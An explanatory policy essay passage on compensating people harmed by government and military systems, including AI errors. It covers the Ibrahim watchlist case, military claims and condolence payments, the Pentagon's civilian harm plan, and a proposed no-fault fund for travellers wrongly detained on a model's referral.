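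In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Ibrahim. He compared a wrong entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because the central database sends copies to other agencies, and correcting the original does not automatically correct the copies. He ordered the government to search all its watchlists and databases, remove or mark the mistaken entries, and certify under oath that it had done so. He also held that the redress programme had been inadequate in her case.

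The form may not explain everything that happened to her. Her lawyers, McManis Faulkner, say the unsealed ruling showed that the government had also put her on the watchlist under a secret exception to its usual standard. The judge called this an easier case than others would be, because the government admitted that it had made a mistake and that she was no threat.

An error by a model could be harder to correct. Ibrahim's lawyers could show the form to the man who had filled it in, but nobody may be able to explain why a model chose the nurse. A model's label can also spread as the ticked boxes did. If an analyst copies "possible smuggler" into another database without recording that a model produced it, the next reader may assume a person reached that conclusion. Each copy should therefore record its source and the version of the model that produced it.

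### Claims for military harm

The US Foreign Claims Act lets military claims commissions pay people abroad for deaths, injuries and damage caused by American forces, for example when a supply truck crushes a car. It excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from combat, and claimants cannot appeal to a court.

The Act makes a narrow exception for aircraft accidents and malfunctions on the way to or from a combat mission. If a drone returning to base crashed into a house because of a faulty navigation system, the family could probably claim. They could not claim if the targeting software had wrongly chosen the house and the drone had bombed it, though this is the error that people fear most from military AI.

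The armed forces can offer condolence payments, which are voluntary and are not an admission of fault. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the United States paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. Such payments can arrive quickly and spare families from proving negligence, but families have no right to them. Congress made $3 million available for these payments in 2020, but the Pentagon paid nothing that year.

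The Netherlands paid a community instead of individuals. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than the planners had expected, and at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch government publicly accepted responsibility only in 2019, and in 2020 it set aside about €4.4 million for local projects such as rebuilding and restoring electricity. A community payment avoids having to work out who lost what, and can help people with no papers. But a man who lost his leg may get only a repaired street, and survivors have sued the Dutch state for individual compensation.

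### What remains of the Pentagon's civilian harm plan

The Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022. It called for more than 100 actions over four years, including setting up teams at the military commands to assess civilian harm, according to Just Security. About 200 people worked on the plan, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, ProPublica reported. The plan also offered a way to make amends, according to Lawfare. The assessments helped families too, because an official finding that a strike killed civilians makes it harder to refuse their families a payment.

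Most of this is now gone. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials told staff in early 2025 that the policy office and the Center would close. The Daily Herald noted that formally closing the Center requires Congress's approval, which may be why it still exists.

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), published in May, found that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). On the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. In July, officials told The Intercept (2026) that the few people left at the Center were not allowed to investigate major incidents such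 as the Minab school strike.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that criticism might lead to the program's partial restoration. Lawfare mentions a military AI bill that would require a civilian harm office.

NSPM-11 gives neither the families nor the nurse any enforceable rights. The White House refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" in its passage on accountability. EPIC objects that these protections also cover non-citizens who count as US persons, such as permanent residents.

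### How a no-fault scheme could work

A no-fault scheme pays people for defined harms without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988. If a listed injury appears within a set time after a listed vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A hypothetical scheme for the border agency could work as follows.

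**Who may claim.** People of any nationality could claim if officers detained them and they had done nothing to warrant it. It should not matter whether software or a person made the mistake. Otherwise the agency could avoid paying by blaming an officer, and somebody in Ibrahim's position would get nothing.

The nurse would have to prove that officers detained her, which the agency's own records confirm. The agency would then have to prove that she had more likely than not done something to warrant the detention. An assessor with security clearance and no ties to the agency would read the logs and decide.

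A person wrongly detained because of an error would get a fixed sum for each night held, and more for proven injuries or lost earnings. The agency would also give them a short explanation and correct their records. When its own checks find a mistake, the agency should pay without waiting for a claim, because many people will never apply.

A central fund would promptly pay a person wrongly detained because of an error, then charge the agency and the contractor. How it charges them determines whether they have a reason to prevent further wrongful detentions. American vaccine makers fund injury compensation through a flat tax, usually 75 cents a dose, so a maker that reduces injuries pays no less per dose. A flat fee per referral would have the same weakness.

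Charging for each successful claim would be better but may still not be enough. If only 100 of the 400 people wrongly detained each year claim, the bill is too low to make testing worthwhile. The fund could instead use a random sample of detentions to estimate how many people were wrongly detained, and charge for all 400 whether or not they claim. At £10,000 each, the bill would then be £4 million, testing would save £2 million, and the fund could use the unclaimed money to look for the other 300 people.

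If the agency and the contractor each paid half the compensation, each would save only £1 million from tests that cost £1.5 million, so neither would pay for the tests alone. Splitting the cost of the tests equally would leave each £250,000 better off. Agreeing this split in the contract would be simpler than arguing over it every year.

The same design could cover civilians harmed in war, much as the proposed war torts would between states. The assessor's work would be harder there, because armed forces rarely have a list of who was inside a building.

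### Objections to paying without fault

The nurse and the other detainees already bear most of the £4 million cost, and the scheme would move it to the organisations that can reduce it. It would also save some legal costs. In Ibrahim's case, the two sides were still in court over her lawyers' fees in 2019. Military payments could be much larger. Paying $100,000 for each of the 157 deaths that the UN mission reported at Minab would cost $15.7 million, more than five times what Congress made available for condolence payments in 2020. A government could reasonably start with detentions and watchlists, where the sums are smaller and the records better.

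Fraud is a minor risk at the border, because the agency can check claims against its detention records. In a war zone, people may claim for relatives who never existed, and armed groups may take a share of the money. The fund could accept statements from neighbours and hospitals for a modest first payment and ask for better evidence before paying more. Some false claims would succeed, but stricter rules would exclude honest families whose papers burned with their house.

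Secrecy is a more serious objection. A smuggler could file a claim to find out what the agency knows about him. Compensating people for detentions limits this risk, because he already knows that officers stopped him. The assessor could also word every refusal identically. However, an innocent person whose claim the assessor refused by mistake would learn just as little, and would need to appeal to a tribunal that could see the file. The scheme would also not help people who never learn that a secret listing lost them a visa or a job, unless the agency looked for them itself.

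Governments could use the payments to buy silence, so the scheme should not require anyone to keep quiet or give up the right to sue. A court could deduct the payment from any later damages. Contractors will want protection from lawsuits in return for paying into the fund. One compromise is the American vaccine programme's rule that people generally have to apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. If a government gave contractors full protection, their incentive to test would depend entirely on what the fund charged them. Every payment should also be reported to the agency's overseer, so that someone notices if an official settles 50 similar cases.

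### Correcting the system as well as paying

Money alone would not help the nurse for long, because she crosses the border 400 times a year and could face the same software the next day. The agency might add her to a list of people whom the software should ignore, much as American screeners do for travellers they have confused with somebody on the watchlist. That works for mistaken identity, where the error affects one person, but a model that misclassifies commuting as smuggling will go on referring her colleagues. If it wrongly refers 310 commuters in a year and 30 of them complain, exceptions for those 30 leave the other 280 exposed to the same error.

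Exceptions can also hide the fault. The people most likely to complain stop being referred, so complaints fall and the system seems to have improved. The next version may even be worse if the agency trains it on past detentions and has recorded the nurse's as a success, because the model will learn that people like her are worth detaining.

A decision to compensate a traveller whom the model wrongly referred should require the agency to change the record involved, add her case to its tests and check other people with similar travel patterns. The agency should also keep running the model on travellers it has cleared, without acting on the results, and count how many the model would still refer.
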